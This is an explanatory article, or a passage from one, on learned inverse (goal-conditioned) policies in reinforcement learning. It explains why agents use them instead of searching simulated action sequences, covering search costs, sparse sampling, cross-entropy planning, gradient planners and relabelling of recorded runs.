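# Why agents use learned inverse policies instead of searching simulated action sequences

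## What is a learned inverse policy?

A learned inverse policy is a function, learned beforehand, that takes an agent's present situation and a desired outcome and directly returns an action. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to bring about some outcome, such as a robot arm, a chess program or an animal. Agents can instead choose an action by simulating many possible courses of action and taking the one that turns out best. The policy is called "inverse" because it goes from a desired outcome to an action, whereas in the physical world actions lead to outcomes. Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour through trial and reward, and the rest comes from the study of movement and from statistics.

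### The arm and the cup

A robot arm has to move a cup across a table to a marked spot. The *state* describes the situation well enough to predict what happens next. Here it consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the cup. An *action* is one setting of the motors, held for, say, a tenth of a second. The *goal* is the state the arm should reach, with the cup standing on the mark. If the arm's controller looks 30 actions ahead, its *horizon* is 30 steps, or three seconds.

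A *policy* is any rule that maps states to actions. Comparing one policy with another requires a score, and reinforcement learning supplies it as a *reward*, a number that the agent receives at each step. For a task with a goal, the simplest reward in Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, is 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. The *value function* V(s) is the total reward that the agent can expect from state s onwards under a given policy. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

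V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and E is the average over chance events. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the quicker route to the mark scores higher. A value function can also rate a state and an action together, which makes it easy to find the best action.

Two further functions describe how the arm behaves, whatever the task. A *forward model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action, s′ = f(s, a). Engineers can write one down from the equations of motion; a forward model learned from data, often one that predicts a compressed description of the state, is a *world model*. An *inverse model* answers the opposite question and returns the action that takes one given state to another, a = h(s, s′). Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models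 for motor control*, tie the two together with one equation. If s* is the state wanted at the next step, then

f(s, h(s, s*)) = s*

The equation means that the forward model, given the inverse model's action, predicts exactly the wanted state. Several actions may produce the same movement, so the inverse model h may not be unique. For some wanted states, no action exists. For example, no setting of the motors carries a cup across a table in a tenth of a second. Both functions also depend on things that the joint angles do not reveal, such as whether the cup is full.

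### Two procedures

*Search* is the choice of an action by comparing simulated futures at the moment of decision. For the arm it goes as follows:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Propose a set of action sequences, each as long as the horizon.
3. Run every sequence through the forward model, one action at a time. Each such run is a *rollout*.
4. Score the rollouts, for instance by how near the cup ends to the mark.
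5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, discard the rest, and return to step 1.

With an inverse policy π, the procedure shrinks:

1. Observe the current state s.
2. Evaluate a = π(s, g), where g is the goal.
3. Carry out a, and return to step 1.

The agent discards 29 of its 30 planned actions because the cup may slip and the forward model is never exact, and a new observation lets it correct for both. An agent's *replanning interval* is the number of actions it carries out before it observes and chooses again. The interval is one action in both lists above, but either procedure can work with a longer interval.

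Search methods differ mainly in how they propose sequences. Random shooting draws them at random and keeps the best one. The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) draws a batch, keeps the best few, draws a new batch around those, and repeats. Neither tries every sequence, because the number of possible sequences multiplies with each step added to the horizon. That growth is the main reason for learning an inverse policy. Even a modest search over 500 sequences of 30 actions requires 15,000 calls to the forward model before the arm moves, compared with a single function evaluation for an inverse policy. However, search is easy to redirect. An engineer who wants the arm to keep clear of a vase can add a penalty at step 4 without changing anything else, whereas an inverse policy accepts only the kind of goal its input was built to hold.

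### Three functions that look alike

Inverse models, inverse policies and ordinary policies all return an action but take different inputs. Writers sometimes use the terms interchangeably.

| Function | Input | Output | For the cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse model | The current state and the very next state | The action that links them | The motor setting that turns the elbow from 30° to 31° in the next tenth of a second |
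| Inverse policy | The current state and a goal at any distance, sometimes with the steps remaining | The action to take now | The motor setting to apply now, with the cup still 60 cm from the mark |
| Ordinary policy | The current state | The action to take now for one fixed reward | The motor setting that leads to the one spot used in training |

An inverse model cannot bring the cup to the mark on its own. Something else has to supply the intermediate states, a tenth of a second apart, and finding good ones is most of the problem. Unlike an inverse model, an inverse policy also has a built-in criterion for preferring one route over another, such as "fewest steps". It needs one because many routes lead to the mark over 30 steps, and the right first action depends on which route counts as better and on what the agent will do afterwards. Over a single step, the laws of motion alone determine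 which actions will work.

If somebody moves the mark, an ordinary policy keeps delivering the cup to the old place until it is retrained, while an inverse policy takes the new position as input. The formal difference is small, because an inverse policy can be treated as an ordinary policy whose state includes the goal. Reinforcement learning researchers usually call it a goal-conditioned policy and sometimes, as Murphy notes, a universal policy.

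The literature uses these terms less consistently than the table does. *Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020) first defines an inverse dynamics model in the standard way, as a map from two successive states to an action. It then gives the same name to a network in its own system, GLAMOR, that assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions leading from a state to a distant goal. To choose an action, GLAMOR samples candidate sequences, scores each by how much likelier the sequence becomes once the goal is given, and carries out the first action of the highest-scoring one. This is random shooting with a learned inverse function used for scoring, so an agent with a learned inverse function may still search.

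### Where the terms come from

Forward and inverse models entered machine learning through the problem of controlling a body. A teacher can show a learner where the hand should have gone, but not which motor commands would have taken it there. In *Internal World Models and Supervised Learning*, Jordan and Rumelhart (1991) showed how a learner can solve this problem by first learning a forward model, then using it to convert an error in the outcome into an error in the command. The forward model can often be learned first because, as *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling* points out, it depends only on the system being controlled, not on the controller.

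Wolpert and Kawato turned the pairing into a hypothesis about the brain. On their account the brain holds many pairs of models, each suited to a context such as "heavy cup" or "light cup". Suppose that a cup looks full and is in fact empty. Its appearance brings in the heavy-cup inverse model, which issues a large lifting command. The cup rises too fast, the heavy-cup forward model turns out to have predicted badly and the light-cup one well, and control passes to the light-cup inverse model. A weight governs how much each pair i contributes to the final command:

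λᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

where eᵢ is the distance between the state that forward model i predicted and the state that followed, and σ is a scaling constant. The weights add up to one, and the pair with the smallest error gets the largest share. Forward models have a job at the moment of action here, but the job is to identify the context. Nothing in the scheme compares simulated futures.

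Goals became an input to reinforcement learning with Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*. Her standard illustration is a delivery robot that receives a new destination after each errand. As Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, puts it, an ordinary policy maps situations to actions, and once the goal varies the policy has to map a situation and a goal to an action. Her method, DG-learning, estimates a quantity DG(s, a, g): the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent starts with action a and acts optimally from then on. It is 0 when s = g, and otherwise

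DG(s, a, g) = 1 + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min DG(s′, a′, g)

where the sum runs over possible next states s′, T is the probability of reaching each one, and the minimum is over the next action a′. To act, the robot looks up the entries for its current state and goal and takes the action with the smallest number. That is already an inverse policy in the sense used here, since it involves no simulation.

The table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so a grid of 100 squares with four moves needs 40,000 entries, against 400 for a single fixed goal. A single step of experience can update the entries for every goal at once, which partly makes up for the table's size. Kaelbling reports that, with this addition, the method learned to reach changing goals with a tenth of the data needed by Q-learning, the standard method for estimating the value of each action in each state. Later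 systems replaced the table with a neural network, which can return an action for combinations of state and goal that never occurred in training, though the action may not be a good one.

The term "amortised" comes from accounting, by way of statistics. To amortise a cost is to spread it over many uses. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) applied the idea to inference, the task of working back from observations to their probable causes. It describes programs that do computation in advance to learn functions from effect to cause, and can then answer many later queries quickly. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) contrasts this with what it calls memoryless algorithms, which start afresh on every query, even a repeated one. Search, in the form listed above, is memoryless in this sense.

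The statisticians also recognised early that saving computation in this way can reduce accuracy. Stuhlmüller and colleagues describe their learned inverses as fast but possibly biased, and therefore use them only to make proposals, which a slower sampling procedure accepts or rejects. In *Iterative Amortized Inference*, Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018) use the term "amortisation gap" for the difference between the answer that a learned function gives in one pass and the answer that full optimisation of the same case would reach. For the arm, this is the difference between the motor setting that π returns and the best one available.

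### Why "model-based" is a different distinction

An older division in reinforcement learning separates *model-based* methods, which use a model of the environment, from *model-free* methods, which don't. Whether a method uses a model is a separate question from whether it searches or uses a policy. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) classifies algorithms by whether their computation is iterative or amortised, and then by whether they produce a plan, meaning a sequence of actions, or a policy, meaning a rule for the next action. Let L be a score made up of expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the choice of action varied. An iterative method adjusts its answer until L is as high as possible for the current state, then does the same for the next state. An amortised method adjusts the parameters of one function so that L is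 high on average over a whole set of states, and afterwards only evaluates the function.

| | Plans | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative | CEM and other sampling planners | Methods from control theory that fit a local policy around the current state |
| Amortised | Almost unexplored in 2020: a function from a state to a whole action sequence | Q-learning, policy-gradient methods |

An inverse policy belongs in the bottom right cell, with the goal as an extra input. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that in practice iterative methods have mostly been model-based and amortised ones mostly model-free, which explains why people conflate the two distinctions. But these pairings aren't necessary, because model-based reinforcement learning, in Murphy's account, means learning a model and then using it to produce behaviour, either by looking ahead at decision time or by computing a policy from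 it in advance.

The second route is common. Dyna, a design from 1990, trains its policy on a mixture of real experience and transitions simulated by a learned model. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from images, trains its policy on simulated rollouts. Its fourth version learned to play the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, without interacting with the game while the policy trained. Dreamer grew out of PlaNet, an earlier agent that also learned a world model but searched through it at every decision. Both are therefore model-based, but PlaNet is iterative and Dreamer is amortised. When Dreamer acts, it still runs part of its world model at each step to condense its observations into the state that the policy takes as input, but it does not simulate alternative futures.

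## How many action sequences would an agent have to simulate?

An agent that can take any of A actions at each of n steps has Aⁿ action sequences to choose from. If the robot arm had only ten motor settings, it would have 10³⁰ possible sequences over its horizon of 30 steps. A computer running a billion rollouts per second would need about 30 trillion years to try them all before choosing a single action. A machine a thousand times faster could search only three steps further ahead in the same time.

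Sequences that begin with the same actions share their first predictions. A program can therefore store the predictions in a tree, with one branch for each action, and compute each prediction once. It then calls the forward model A + A² + … + Aⁿ times instead of n × Aⁿ times. For the arm, this reduces the number of calls by a factor of 27, but extending the horizon by two steps would increase it by a larger factor.

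*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives the classic count for chess. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives 10¹²⁰ variations. Shannon wrote that a machine calculating one variation per microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, but 10¹²⁰ microseconds is actually about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

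Shannon also considered a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every possible position, which is a policy written out as a table. It would need about 10⁴³ entries, which Shannon judged equally impractical. The dictionary is still smaller than the list of variations by a factor of 10⁷⁷, because vast numbers of different games pass through the same positions.

### Random search with a perfect model

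In practice, agents sample sequences instead of trying all of them. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how quickly sampling can fail. An agent starts at one end of a chain of states. One action moves it a step along the chain, and every other action sends it to a state it cannot leave. The only reward is at the far end of the chain. The agent has a perfect forward model and knows the true value of every state. It searches by random shooting, drawing m sequences of n actions.

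Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences avoids the dead end. A single draw therefore misses it with probability 1 − 1/Aⁿ, and the chance that at least one of the m draws finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With ten actions and 1,000 rollouts, the chance P of finding the right sequence is about 0.63 for a horizon of three steps and about 10⁻⁷ for a horizon of ten. Raising P to 0.5 at ten steps would take about seven billion rollouts. Drawing sequences at random causes some of the failures. There are exactly 1,000 three-step sequences, so a program that tried them in order would be certain to find the right one.

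The forward model is already perfect, so improving it cannot raise these odds, but shortening the horizon can. If the agent simulates each of the ten actions for one step and compares the values of the resulting states, it picks the right action every time. Agents that search with learned models commonly use three-step horizons, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the growth of the search space and the buildup of prediction errors over longer rollouts.

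The chain is an extreme case because one wrong action makes the whole sequence fail, and a near miss scores no better than a complete failure. Many real tasks are less strict, and several of the methods described below depend on that.

### When outcomes are uncertain

When the outcomes of actions depend on chance, an agent can do better than any fixed sequence by letting later actions depend on what happens. Suppose a push sends a cup to the left or right of a post with equal probability, and the next action has to match the side. Every fixed sequence of two actions succeeds half the time, while a plan to push, look where the cup went, and then choose the matching action always succeeds.

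A plan of this kind is *contingent*, meaning it specifies an action for every situation that may arise. There are far more contingent plans than fixed sequences. With two actions, two possible outcomes for each action and five steps, there are 2⁵ = 32 fixed sequences. A contingent plan contains one decision at the first step, two at the second (one for each outcome of the first), then four, eight and sixteen, which makes 31 decisions. Each decision has two options, so there are 2³¹ contingent plans, or more than two billion. In general, with A actions, b outcomes per action and n steps, a plan contains (bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1) decisions, so there are A^((bⁿ − 1)/(b − 1)) plans.

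A planner can avoid listing every plan because what the agent should do if the cup goes left does not depend on what it would do if the cup went right. The planner can therefore settle each decision separately. It starts at the last step, chooses the best action in each possible situation, and records the resulting value. It then uses these values to settle the step before, which is called *backing up* values through the tree. Each step multiplies the number of leaves by four (two actions times two outcomes), so five steps give 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves, or (Ab)ⁿ in general. This is far fewer than the two billion plans, but still 32 times the number of fixed sequences, and that ratio grows with every step.

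An agent can also ignore contingencies, search over fixed sequences and replan after each observation. Weinstein and Littman's *Open-Loop Planning in Large-Scale Stochastic Domains* presents a planner of this type for problems such as humanoid walking, and its computation grows only linearly with the number of samples. Replanning corrects many errors, but not all. Suppose the arm could also grip the cup from above, which works 60% of the time. A search over fixed sequences gives the push a 50% chance of success, so the agent chooses the grip. It never pushes, so it never reaches the point where replanning would have shown the push to be better.

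### Sparse sampling and its lower bound

Backing up values has a problem of its own when an action can have very many outcomes. A cup may come to rest at any of countless points on the table, and a tree with a branch for each of them would be infinitely wide after one step. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a planner needs only a limited sample of the outcomes, however many there are. Their planner has access to a simulator: given a state and an action, it returns the reward and one randomly drawn next state. To estimate the value of a state s with h steps to go, the algorithm works as follows:

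1. If h = 0, return 0.
2. For each of the k actions, call the simulator C times to obtain C next states.
3. Estimate the value of each of these states by applying the same procedure with h − 1 steps to go.
4. Rate each action by its immediate reward plus the discounted average of the C estimates.
5. Return the highest rating.

In symbols, the rating of action a is

Q̂ₕ(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (1/C) · Σ V̂ₕ₋₁(s′)

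where the sum runs over the C sampled next states s′, and V̂ₕ(s) is the largest Q̂ₕ(s, a) over all actions. The agent runs the procedure from its current state with h = H, carries out the action with the highest rating, and starts again from wherever it lands.

Each level multiplies the work by k actions times C samples, so the total work is on the order of (kC)ᴴ, which does not depend on the number of states. Step 4 uses only the average value of the outcomes, and a sample of C outcomes can estimate that average well even if it represents the full range of outcomes very poorly. Similarly, the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people surveyed and hardly on the size of the country.

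Discounting keeps the errors under control. At the bottom of the tree the estimate is simply 0, which may be wrong by as much as Vmax, the largest total reward possible. If sampling adds an error of at most λ at each level, the error one level higher is at most

αₙ₊₁ = γ(λ + αₙ), with α₀ = Vmax

Since γ is below 1, the initial error shrinks as the algorithm works upwards. Kearns and colleagues show that, with suitable H and C, the agent's expected total reward from every state is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best possible.

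With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of one tenth of Vmax, the formulas in the proof of this guarantee require a depth of 79 and about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples per action, or roughly 10⁸⁷⁰ calls to the simulator for one decision. A variant that takes fewer samples at deeper levels reduces the running time to its square root, which is still far above Shannon's figure for chess. The theorem matters because it shows that a huge number of states is not in itself an obstacle to planning, which leaves the length of the horizon as the obstacle.

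Kearns and colleagues also proved that no planner can avoid this dependence in general. Their proof uses a binary tree of depth H, where each state offers two actions that lead with certainty to different states one level down. The only reward is at one leaf, chosen at random. To act well at the root, a planner has to find out which half of the tree contains that leaf, but a simulator call that returns zero rules out only the state it reached. The planner must therefore expect to check a fixed fraction of the 2ᴴ leaves, which takes on the order of 2ᴴ calls. A tree of depth 30 has about a billion leaves.

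The lower bound holds for every planner whose only source of information is the simulator. Established methods for shortening search either rely on some regularity that the tree with the hidden leaf lacks or use information that the simulator does not provide. Whether an agent that learns escapes the bound or only faces it earlier is a separate question.

### Merging repeated states

Different action sequences often lead to the same state, and a planner that recognises this can explore the state once. On an open grid with four moves, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten steps, but they end on only 121 different squares. A planner that merges repeated squares at each step needs 1,540 calls to the forward model. Kearns and colleagues make the general point that if the agent can reach only N₀ states, the tree never grows wider than N₀, and its size is on the order of N₀ × H. The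 cost then grows linearly with the horizon, H.

Merging also solves the absorbing chain. All the wrong actions lead to the same dead end, so with ten actions and ten steps, a planner that expands each state once needs about 100 simulator calls, while random search would need billions of rollouts. Merging doesn't help in the binary tree because no two paths reach the same state.

Most problems lie between these extremes. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) measured the savings from merging in three board games. Merging reduced the smallest sufficient search tree about fourfold in chess at a depth of nine moves and about ninefold in checkers at a depth of fifteen, but by less in Othello. In chess and checkers, a move changes only a few squares, so the same moves in a different order often give the same position. A move in Othello can change many squares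 at once. For a robot arm, whose joint angles vary continuously, two sequences almost never arrive at exactly the same state, so the planner has to treat nearby states as equal. Dividing the angle and speed of each of seven joints into ten levels would still leave 10¹⁴ distinct states.

### Alpha-beta pruning

In games with an opponent, a planner can evaluate fewer positions in a different way. Shannon illustrates the basic calculation with a small tree in which White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black picks the reply that is worst for White, which makes White's moves worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. A full search evaluates nine positions. But once White knows that the first move guarantees +1, a single reply worth less than +1 is enough to reject another move, and the planner can skip Black's remaining replies to it. If the planner happens to check such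 a reply first for both of the other moves, it evaluates only 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 positions. This method, called *alpha-beta pruning*, always returns the same value as the full search.

The smallest possible number of leaves for w moves per position and a depth of d is w^⌈d/2⌉ + w^⌊d/2⌋ − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the average of 35 moves that Plaat and colleagues give for chess, a search ten moves deep shrinks from 35¹⁰ leaves (about 3 × 10¹⁵) to about 2 × 35⁵ (105 million). In the best case, the program can search twice as deep for the same effort, but the number of leaves still grows exponentially with depth.

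Pruning saves work when the program examines good moves first, and saves nothing when it examines the worst moves first. In the three tournament programs that Plaat and colleagues tested, the first move tried at deeply searched positions was good enough to end the examination of that position more than 90% of the time. The programs achieved this partly by searching to a shallow depth first, then starting the next, deeper search with the best move they had found. Pruning therefore needs a fairly reliable guess about the best action. It also needs an opponent whose interests oppose the agent's, which a robot arm moving a cup does not have.

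### Value estimates at the leaves

If an agent can estimate how good a state is, it can stop simulating long before the task ends. Shannon proposed this for chess. His evaluation function adds up the pieces on each side, counting 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and makes small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The program looks a few moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches and carries those values back through the simulated moves to choose its next one. Shannon warned that such an estimate means little in the middle of an exchange. For example, White appears to be far ahead just after capturing a queen, even if Black is about to recapture.

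The recursion for αₙ shows how much search a value estimate can replace. If the planner replaces the zeros at the bottom of the tree with estimates, the initial error changes from Vmax to the largest error in those estimates. With γ = 0.9, making the estimates ten times more accurate removes the need for about 22 levels of search. With a perfect estimate, one level is enough, as in the chain. This only works if the estimate is accurate in the states that the search reaches. If it is too high in some of them, the search tends to steer towards those states, and Chang and colleagues found control tasks in which adding search made an agent worse.

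A crude estimate of each action's value may be enough. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analysed 155 problems without chance events, taken from Atari games, other video games and small gridworlds. They rated each action by the average reward that followed if the agent took it and then acted at random. In 104 of the problems, always taking the highest-rated action was optimal.

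They then defined the *effective horizon* of a problem as

H = k + log_A m

where k is the number of steps that a planner has to search exhaustively, m is the number of random rollouts it needs from each leaf, and the planner chooses k to make H as small as possible. The total cost is T²Aᴴ simulated steps for a task of T steps. In the worst case, by contrast, an algorithm that has to discover the solution by trial needs almost exactly T × Aᵀ/2 steps. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst case comes to about 10²⁵ steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, and two standard learning algorithms solved the problem in fewer than 1.5 million steps.

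Whether random play is informative depends on how the rewards are arranged. If every correct action adds 1 to the score, random play after a correct first action gives a higher average total than random play after a wrong one, even if the agent receives the whole score only at the end. The effective horizon therefore stays short. If only one of the Aᵀ possible sequences earns a reward, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the measure to problems with chance events.

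Knowing the general form of the value function is much less useful than knowing its values. Shannon's formula is a weighted sum of features such as the number of queens. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that even if some weighted sum of d known features gives the exact value of every action in every state, a planner that has to find the weights may need a number of simulator calls that grows exponentially with d or the horizon, whichever is smaller. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) gives a more favourable result for problems in which a weighted sum gives the optimal value of each state and the number of actions is fixed. The number of calls then grows only polynomially with the horizon and the number of features. But the number of actions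 appears in the exponent, so the method suits problems with very few actions.

### Guided sampling

With continuous actions the number of sequences is infinite, and any count depends on how finely one divides the range of each motor. The simulated humanoid in a widely used set of control tasks has 21 joints to drive. Ten settings for each joint over three steps already make 10⁶³ sequences. Planners nevertheless control it with about a thousand rollouts per decision. Most of them use the cross-entropy method (CEM) or a close relative. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, describe a typical version:

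1. Write an action sequence as a list of numbers, one for each motor at each step. Choose a mean μ and a spread σ for every number in the list.
2. Draw N sequences from normal distributions with these means and spreads, and cut off any value outside the permitted range.
3. Run each sequence through the forward model and compute its cost, for example the squared distance between the final state and the goal.
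4. Keep the K sequences with the lowest cost, called the *elites*.
5. Replace μ and σ with the mean and the standard deviation of the elites, without letting σ fall below a fixed minimum.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a few times, then carry out the first action of the cheapest sequence found.

Implementations of CEM vary. The version in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025), for instance, returns the final mean instead of the best-scoring sequence. The plain CEM that Cai and colleagues used for comparison samples N = 256 sequences in each of four rounds, for a total of 1,024 rollouts. A learned policy suggests the sequence they use as the initial mean, so the search begins in a promising region.

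CEM works if good sequences resemble other good sequences, because otherwise the elites don't indicate where to look next. The absorbing chain violates this condition because all sequences except one score zero. The elites are therefore an arbitrary selection, and the new mean is no better than the old one.

Errors in the model can also make the method fail. Cai and colleagues distinguish between *search error*, where the search misses a sequence that the model would rank above the one selected, and *ranking error*, where the model ranks sequences above others that do better in reality. More searching can reduce only search error. To see how ranking errors affect later rounds, they ran CEM with a 15-step horizon on a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated cheetah. In the first of four rounds, they replaced the model's 32 elites with the 32 sequences that had performed best when executed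 in the simulator. The other three rounds used the model as before. In all 12 runs, this lowered the real cost of the sequence that CEM finally selected. A bad ranking in the first round therefore makes the final sequence worse, because it determines where all later samples fall.

Guided sampling delays the effect of a growing horizon but doesn't remove it. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) tested several planners on Push-T, a task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. The table shows the percentage of 500 trials that each planner solved at different horizons.

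| Planner | 10 steps | 30 steps | 40 steps | 50 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 100 | 76.0 | 61.4 | 30.2 | 7.2 | 2.8 |
| Plain gradient descent | 99.2 | 69.0 | 51.0 | 37.6 | 16.4 | 6.4 |
| GRASP | 100 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 43.4 | 26.2 | 10.4 |

A trial counted as solved if the plan reached the goal according to the world model, so inaccuracies in the model cannot explain the decline. CEM failed to find sequences that would have worked. Its median time for a successful trial also rose from 1.3 seconds at 10 steps to more than two minutes at 80.

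### Gradients

CEM uses the forward model as a black box, putting sequences in and reading costs out. If the model is a neural network and the actions are continuous, a planner can also calculate the gradient of the cost, which shows how to adjust every number in the sequence to lower the cost fastest. Cai and colleagues count one gradient as three rollouts, however many numbers the sequence contains. Testing the 63 numbers of a three-step humanoid sequence one at a time would take at least 63 rollouts.

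A gradient shows only how small changes to the current action sequence would affect the result. Psenka and colleagues point out that a successful route often has to lead away from the goal at first, for instance around an obstacle. Plain gradient descent, the second row of the table, may stop in front of the obstacle, where every small change makes the plan worse. Long rollouts are also hard to optimise because they apply the model to its own output many times, so a slight change in an early action may have an enormous effect at the end or almost none. GRASP, the planner that Psenka and colleagues propose, adjusts the intermediate states as well as the actions, penalises states that do not follow from one another, and adds random noise to help the plan out of dead ends. It does best from 50 steps onwards, but even it solves only about one trial in ten at 80 steps.

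Combining gradients with sampling helps in some tasks and makes little difference in others. Cai and colleagues tested 52 trained agents on 32 control tasks, comparing two uses of the same planning budget. One was CEM with extra samples, and the other was CEM that refined its best candidates with a few gradient steps. In ten agents, refinement clearly lowered the cost predicted by the model. It raised their scores by an average of 67.8 points, on a scale that ends at about 1,000, compared with 0.2 points for the other 42. Nine of the ten control a humanoid or a dog, the bodies with the most joints, where a thousand samples cover the smallest part of the space. This fits the argument from counting, although something else about these two bodies may be responsible. Refinement also increased the time per decision from 8 to 41 milliseconds, because gradient steps must run one after another, while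 a GPU can run a batch of rollouts at once.

The exponential count therefore rules out exhaustive search in all but the smallest problems, and blind sampling in problems where success is rare. Search can still work when it is guided by repeated states, an opponent's best replies, a smooth cost function or a good value estimate. Two of the most effective guides, the value estimate at the leaves and the sequence from which CEM starts, are usually learned. So the count alone cannot justify replacing search with an inverse policy. The choice depends on how good a learned policy can become and how much training it needs.

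## How is an inverse policy learned, and when does it choose wrongly?

An inverse policy learns from examples, each consisting of a state, a goal and the action to take. The actions can come from recordings of earlier behaviour, a forward model or a planner. Their source largely determines which mistakes the policy will make.

### Relabelling recorded runs

Any recorded run shows how to reach the states it passed through, whatever the agent was trying to do at the time. Suppose the robot arm tries to carry the cup to the mark and leaves it 20 cm short. The run is a failed attempt to reach the mark, but it is a valid demonstration of how to bring the cup to the place where it ended up. *Relabelling* means entering that place as the goal and training on the run as a success:

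1. Record a run of states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …
2. Pick a step t and a gap of h steps.
3. Store sₜ as the current state, sₜ₊ₕ as the goal, h as the steps remaining and aₜ as the action to learn.
4. Adjust the parameters θ of the policy π to reduce the average squared error over many such examples:

L(θ) = E‖π(sₜ, sₜ₊ₕ, h) − aₜ‖²

A run of 30 actions yields 465 training examples, one for each pair of its 31 states. The training is ordinary regression and needs neither a reward nor a forward model. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, used this loss with h drawn at random between 1 and 50 steps. Their states were compressed descriptions from an existing world model. Training took about 20 minutes per task on one GPU, and the resulting policy, GC-IDM, matched or beat CEM in most of their tests.

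Relabelling became popular in 2017 with hindsight experience replay, which used relabelled runs to train a value function. Goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), from 2019, dropped the value function and alternated between running the current policy and training it to imitate its own relabelled runs. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaced the goal with a command, such as collecting a given amount of reward within a given time. GLAMOR, from 2020, applied relabelling to whole sequences of actions. Decision transformers, from 2021, use the type of neural network used in language models to predict the next action from the history of the run and the total reward still wanted. The total reward of a run is its *return*, and a policy that takes a desired return as its goal is *return-conditioned*.

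Relabelled examples cover only goals that the agent has already reached. An untrained arm that moves at random rarely shifts the cup more than a few centimetres, so its recordings contain no example of reaching a goal 60 cm away. Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues (2023) studied a simple remedy in *Learning Control by Iterative Inversion*. The agent runs its current policy with the desired outcomes as goals, records what happens, relabels those runs, retrains the policy and repeats. The loss never compares a run with the desired outcome, so the desired outcomes affect training only by determining which runs the agent collects.

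Leibovich and colleagues proved that this procedure can close the gap, because each round resembles a step of Newton's method for solving equations. The proof requires the system to be close to linear. If the action and the outcome are single numbers, the outcome's sensitivity to the action must vary by less than a factor of two. Robots that make and break contact with objects violate such conditions, yet the method converged in every simulated task they tried. They had to add random noise to the actions because the agent did not explore enough without it.

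### Averaging over different routes

Suppose a vehicle has to drive around an obstacle. Half of the recorded runs steer 30 degrees to the left and half steer 30 degrees to the right. If the policy returns an angle a, counted as positive to the right, its average squared error is

½(a − 30)² + ½(a + 30)² = a² + 900

The error is smallest at a = 0, so regression produces a policy that drives straight into the obstacle. More data would not help, because the policy already minimizes the loss. The same problem occurs when a robot arm can reach a point with its elbow up or down, because the average of the two postures generally puts the hand somewhere else.

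Giving the policy the number of steps remaining reduces the problem by excluding routes of other lengths, but it does not help when two routes have equal length, as in the example. *Physical AI* (2026) names two general solutions for inverse models: predicting a distribution with several peaks, or adding a rule for choosing among the actions that would work.

Jordan and Rumelhart's method from 1991 is of the second type. It trains the inverse model through a forward model, so that the loss measures the outcome of an action instead of its distance from a recorded action. With f as the forward model, h as the inverse model and s* as the wanted state, the loss is

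L = ‖f(s, h(s, s*)) − s*‖²

The learner trains f on recorded transitions and then keeps it fixed. It feeds the action proposed by h into f, compares the predicted state with s*, and uses the derivatives of f to calculate how to change the action to reduce the error. It then adjusts h to propose actions changed in that way. In the obstacle example, steering 30 degrees either way gives a loss near zero, while driving straight gives a large one. The inverse model h therefore learns to steer to one side, and its starting parameters determine which side.

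For a distant goal, the learner can alternate between the policy and the forward model for h steps, then measure how far the final state is from the goal. Gradients over long rollouts are again a difficulty, but the agent now faces it in training instead of at every decision. The method also needs a forward model with usable derivatives, and errors in that model can teach the policy actions that work only in simulation. Jordan and Rumelhart reduced the effect of model errors by comparing the real outcome with the goal and using the model only to find the direction of the correction.

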